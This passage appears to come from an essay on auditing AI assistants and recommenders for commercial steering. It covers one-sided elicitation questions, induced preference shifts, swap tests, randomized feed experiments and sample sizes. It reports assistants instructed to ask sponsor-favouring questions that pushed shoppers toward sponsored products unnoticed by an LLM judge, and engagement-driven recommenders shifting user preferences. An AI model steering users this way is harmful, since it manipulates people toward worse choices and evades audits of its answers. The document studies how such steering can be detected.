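In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Jiapeng Li (2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Each pair has scores out of 10 for comfort, battery life and one other feature, say sound quality:

| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 103 | 114 |
| Sound | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 |

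A shopping assistant asks two simulated users which matters more, comfort or battery life, and both truthfully say comfort. One gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. The other gives comfort 0.68 and sound 0.22. A separate program receives the list of products and the user's answer, but no information about which product has a sponsor. It recommends product B to both users.

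Li scores each product like this:

**value = sum of (weight × score / 10) − (price − lowest price) / 400**

For the user who cares most about sound, A is worth 0.760 (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6) and B is worth 0.525. For the other user, A is worth 0.530 and B is worth 0.801. The same conversation therefore led to good advice for one user and bad advice for the other, and someone who read it couldn't tell which user got the good advice.

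The recommending program used the information it had sensibly. If every mix of weights was equally likely initially, the answer raises the expected weight on comfort from a third to a half and leaves sound at a third. With those weights, B is worth about 0.71 and A 0.60. The question caused the problem because it covered B's best feature and one on which the products are equal, but left out A's best feature. Asking about sound and comfort would have distinguished the two users.

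Li tested this kind of question in 40 cases, making each product the sponsored one in turn. With neutral questions, a language model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases, as expected if sponsorship made no difference, because one shopper in five could afford neither product. When the assistant was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off than with a neutral question, and none better off.

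A milder instruction, that the platform benefited from the sponsored product but the assistant should remain helpful, changed nothing. The assistant still asked about both features that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases.

Another language model then judged 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five shoppers had lost more than 0.05 in value. But when the same judge checked whether the question covered the main trade-off between the products, it flagged all 20. An auditor should therefore check what an assistant leaves out of its questions as well as how it uses the answers. However, a coverage check detects one-sided questions whether or not they cause harm, and most of these 20 shoppers lost little or nothing.

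Li also tried a safeguard called a regret certificate. Regret is the value a shopper loses by getting the recommended product instead of her best option. A program works out the largest regret possible under any preferences that fit her answer, and certifies the recommendation if this is no more than 0.05. After the question about comfort and battery life, a shopper might still care only about sound, in which case her regret from B would be 0.53, so the program can't certify B. After a question about sound and comfort, the largest possible regret would be below 0.03 whichever she preferred.

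When the program can't certify a recommendation, the assistant asks a neutral question. The program certified 34 of the 40 recommendations after neutral questions but only 16 after one-sided ones. The extra question then removed nearly all of the regret, but this was no better than asking a neutral question in the first place, and shoppers had to answer a second question in 60% of the one-sided cases. The program also failed to certify 12 of the 16 recommendations in which the sponsored product was the best choice.

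This is one small study with invented shoppers, whose preferences never changed, and product categories built from the same template. It shows that a one-sided question can do harm that a check of the final answer misses, but not how often real assistants ask such questions. The mild instruction had no detectable effect, which is some reason not to assume that real assistants ask them.

Using a language model as the judge also causes more ordinary problems. *Just Ask for a Table*, the replication of the travel-booking experiment, describes a first attempt in which some judges ran out of space before answering. As a result, the tested models seemed to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7% of the time, when the original results implied about 65%. In another case, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsor" there, and concluded that they had hidden the sponsorship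 from users only 3% of the time. Counting manipulative phrases won't solve this, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such phrases didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds.

### Predicting a shift before release

To tell whether a system changes what people want, an auditor needs some idea of what they would have wanted without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate this before a company releases a new recommender.

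In one method, researchers train a model to guess a user's preferences at each step, using records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, in which people are more likely to pick items they value more. They train the model until its guesses, combined with this rule, predict the choices people made.

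The trained model can simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that nobody has used. The new recommender picks a list of items, the model predicts which one the user would choose, and the simulation adds the predicted choice to her history before the next round. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of preferences she might end up with.

The researchers also need something to compare these preferences with. Ideally, they would know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything on offer and take it all in. Since nobody can do that, they simulate a recommender that shows items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They measure the distance between the two paths like this:

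**distance = sum over her choices of (value under induced preferences − value under natural preferences)**

Induced preferences are the ones the saver develops while using the system under test. Suppose a finance app leads her to read three articles, which she values at 8, 9 and 9 when she reads them. If the app had shown her random articles instead, she would have had her natural preferences and valued the same three at 8, 5 and 3. The differences are 0, 4 and 6, so the distance is 10. A company that measured only her enjoyment would record a total of 26 and conclude that she was satisfied.

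This measure detects one kind of change, in which people come to like what the system gives them. If the two sets of values were swapped, the distance would be −10, even though her preferences had moved just as far. The measure also leaves out anything she didn't choose. If the app never showed her articles about bonds and she lost interest in them, the distance wouldn't include that. Carroll and colleagues accept that other measures could replace it.

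They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. In some parts of the circle users were more predictable, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. These are the averages for 1,000 runs, with the distance found by subtraction:

| Recommender | Value at the time | Value under natural preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
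| Rewarded for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-run recommender performed best by the usual standard and changed its users the most. By the end, they were enjoying items that they would on the whole have disliked without its influence. The penalty removed more than 90% of this difference, but it also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised version. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though a company that depends on engagement is unlikely to consider it so.

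These figures rely on the users' true preferences, which the researchers knew because they had invented them. When they used the preferences their model had inferred from choices, the distance was 3.5 instead of 8.6 for the unpenalised long-run recommender, and 1.5 instead of 0.7 for the penalised one. The ranking was still right, so an auditor might be able to use the method to find out which of two recommenders shifts people more, but I wouldn't trust its estimate of how much.

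The baseline rests on some strong assumptions. A random recommender still influences people, and treating natural shifts as safe makes even useful teaching look suspicious. In their later paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues note that anyone who claims influence has to answer the question "relative to what?" They compare against a system that does nothing, which is hard to define in practice.

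A baseline for comparison is even harder to define for an assistant. An assistant that recommended funds at random would advise the saver badly. If it said nothing, she might ask a colleague or watch videos about cryptocurrency, and her preferences would change anyway. The most useful comparison is probably with something she could realistically have used instead, such as a plain questionnaire with the answer options in random order.

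Researchers can also look for signs of influence in old records without simulating any alternative. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how difficult it is for users to change their preferences. The barrier rose over time among users who had changed their preferences. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether Amazon's recommendations raised it or the books and customers had changed.

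### Tests with real people and products

Four kinds of test avoid the need to predict preferences. Each requires different access and misses something different:

| Test | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assign people to different systems at random | Control over what people see | Influence from before the test, or that both systems share |
| Swap the sponsor or the order, keeping the user the same | Control over the assistant's instructions or the list of options | Leans unrelated to the sponsor or the order |
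| Measure preferences later with an independent questionnaire | Contact with users before and after | Steered choices that leave preferences unchanged |
| Tell people about the steering and let them choose again | Knowledge of how the assistant steered them | Steering that people have come to endorse |

If people are randomly assigned to different systems, the groups should otherwise develop alike, so a difference between their averages is good evidence that the systems influenced them. Companies can easily run such tests and routinely do to increase sales. Outsiders can sometimes run them too. Gauthier and colleagues ran one without help from X because the platform already let users choose between two feeds.

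Where a platform offers no such choice, researchers can use a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how the extension captures the feed, changes it and adds elements such as a short survey. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used an extension to run a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned each person to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between parties. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds, so the full effect may be larger.

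Doing this with an assistant would be harder. An extension could hide or reorder parts of a reply, but it couldn't easily make the assistant ask a different question. Researchers can build their own chat service on the same model, as the bookshop experiment did, but this tests the model without the company's instructions, memory or advertisements.

The choice of comparison group also matters. A study that only switched X's algorithm off would have missed the algorithm's earlier influence. In Akbulut and colleagues' health study, people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way moved further in that direction less often after talking to it than after reading the cards, unless the model was instructed to manipulate. The cards were also one-sided, so this comparison doesn't show that the model had little influence.

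An auditor can test for steering by keeping the user's request the same and changing only the sponsor. Suppose an assistant advises the same scripted saver 400 times. In 200 conversations its instructions name a stock fund as the sponsor, and in the other 200 they name a bond fund. If the assistant recommends the stock fund 70% of the time when that fund is the sponsor and 45% of the time when the bond fund is, sponsorship accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. The auditor doesn't have to know which fund is right for the saver, because her needs were the same throughout.

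Salvi and colleagues used the same idea when they chose the sponsored books at random. The method would also have detected Li's one-sided questions, because sponsored products won 70% of the time instead of 40%, even though the judge flagged no problem in the final answers.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested AI agents that shop for people. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. All three models they studied favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Telling a model to ignore position didn't reduce these preferences much. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, it switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. The models are old now, but the switch is a good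 reason to repeat the test after every update.

A swap test can't detect a bias that stays the same whoever the sponsor is. If an assistant learned in training to favour stocks, it may recommend them equally often with either sponsor. Changing the order of the questions might reveal some of this bias, but only if the order causes it. Since a scripted saver has no preferences to change, the test measures bias in the advice, not the advice's effect on people.

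Outsiders usually can't choose the sponsor, but they can send a product the same request several times and then vary it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) did this with 171 online tools that return advertisements to AI agents. They measured the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (no ads in common) to 1 (identical sets). Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. The overlap fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the purpose, for example by asking where to buy the product.

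Repeating the query first was essential because it showed how much the results vary on their own. But the comparison shows only that the ads respond to the query, which could be helpful targeting or something worse. Only 9.3% of the ads collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and the researchers couldn't tell who had inserted 42% of them. An outside auditor may therefore not know which sponsor to look for.

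Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertisements in a chatbot already on the market. It found that ChatGPT shows them below its answer, separate from the text, as OpenAI had promised. That is reassuring about their placement, but placement alone can't show that the advertisements have no effect on the answers.

If the saver's assistant says that she has become bolder, someone else should check. An independent organisation could give her a long risk questionnaire before she first uses the assistant and again a few months later. If the assistant had merely learned to get bold answers to its own questions, her results would show no effect. The questionnaire has to be the same both times, because different measures of risk tolerance agree so poorly. A group that didn't use the assistant should also take it both times, since a good year in the market could make everyone bolder.

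This test would not detect what happened to the headphone buyers, because a questionnaire measures changes in preferences and theirs never changed, although some of them bought the wrong product. It also relies on participants to keep answering surveys. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey but only 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that people dropped out of one group more than another, which would have biased the comparison.

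The last test is to **tell people about the steering** and let them choose again. If they change their choices more often than a group that nobody tried to persuade, that is evidence that they don't stand behind their original choices. In the bookshop experiment, the difference was about 4 percentage points. A better version would offer people the other books again and describe the steering in neutral words.

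Only someone who knows what the assistant did can run this test, and that is usually the company. The test is also little help in judging people who don't change their minds, because thorough steering can produce the same answer as a real preference.

To detect steering by a financial assistant, I would combine random assignment with an independent questionnaire. The company would give some users a version that asks its questions in random order and has no information about commissions, and an outside body would measure all users' risk tolerance before and after they use the assistant. Swap tests are much cheaper, so they could run before every release.

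### Why one person's score proves little

Even a well-designed test is subject to random error. Suppose the saver scores 50 on a risk questionnaire before she uses an assistant and 60 a few months later. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.61, her two scores must differ by about 17 points before random error becomes an unlikely explanation, so it could easily account for her 10-point rise. Even a 20-point rise would not show that the assistant changed her preferences, because the cause could have been a pay rise or a conversation with her sister.

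Averages are much more precise, because random errors in many people's scores largely cancel. The number of people needed to detect a given shift is roughly:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²**

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an average shift of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 400 people in each group. A study with 800 people would probably detect this shift, even though it is far too small to see in one person's scores.

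Salvi and colleagues also chose a sample size of 400 people per group, to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share choosing a sponsored book. The sample sizes match because both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation when people split almost evenly between the two choices.

Measuring people beforehand and adjusting for that score reduces the number needed further, to about 250 per group if the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.61. Halving the size of the shift to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. A simple comparison would need more than 20,000 people per group to detect the effect that Stray and colleagues found. They used fewer by combining the five alternative rankings and comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones.

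An average can also hide steering that affects only a few people, as it would have with the models that manipulated a small minority of simulated users. If an assistant raised the scores of only 2% of savers by 20 points, the average would rise by 0.4, and an auditor would need nearly 10,000 people per group to detect it. A flattering assistant could be even harder to detect, because it might make bold savers bolder and cautious ones more cautious, leaving the average unchanged. Auditors should also compare the spread of scores, and look separately at groups who may be easier to influence, such as people who have just lost money.

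A large company has more than enough users to run the test, whether it chooses to or a regulator requires it. The results would also help with the legal problem of showing what customers would otherwise have chosen. A regulator could establish that an assistant had steered thousands of people even if it couldn't identify which individuals were steered.

Group results can show at best how likely it is that a particular person was steered. In the bookshop study, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. So at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book after persuasion (34.4 of every 61.2) would have chosen something else without it. If nothing else is known about one of these people, persuasion more likely than not changed her choice.

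Most steering would probably be weaker than that. Listing the bold answers first raised the share of the Chinese robo-adviser's clients in the boldest category from 48% to 57%. If the order moved nobody in the opposite direction, about one in six of the clients in that category were there because of it. A client's own answers don't show whether she is one of them.
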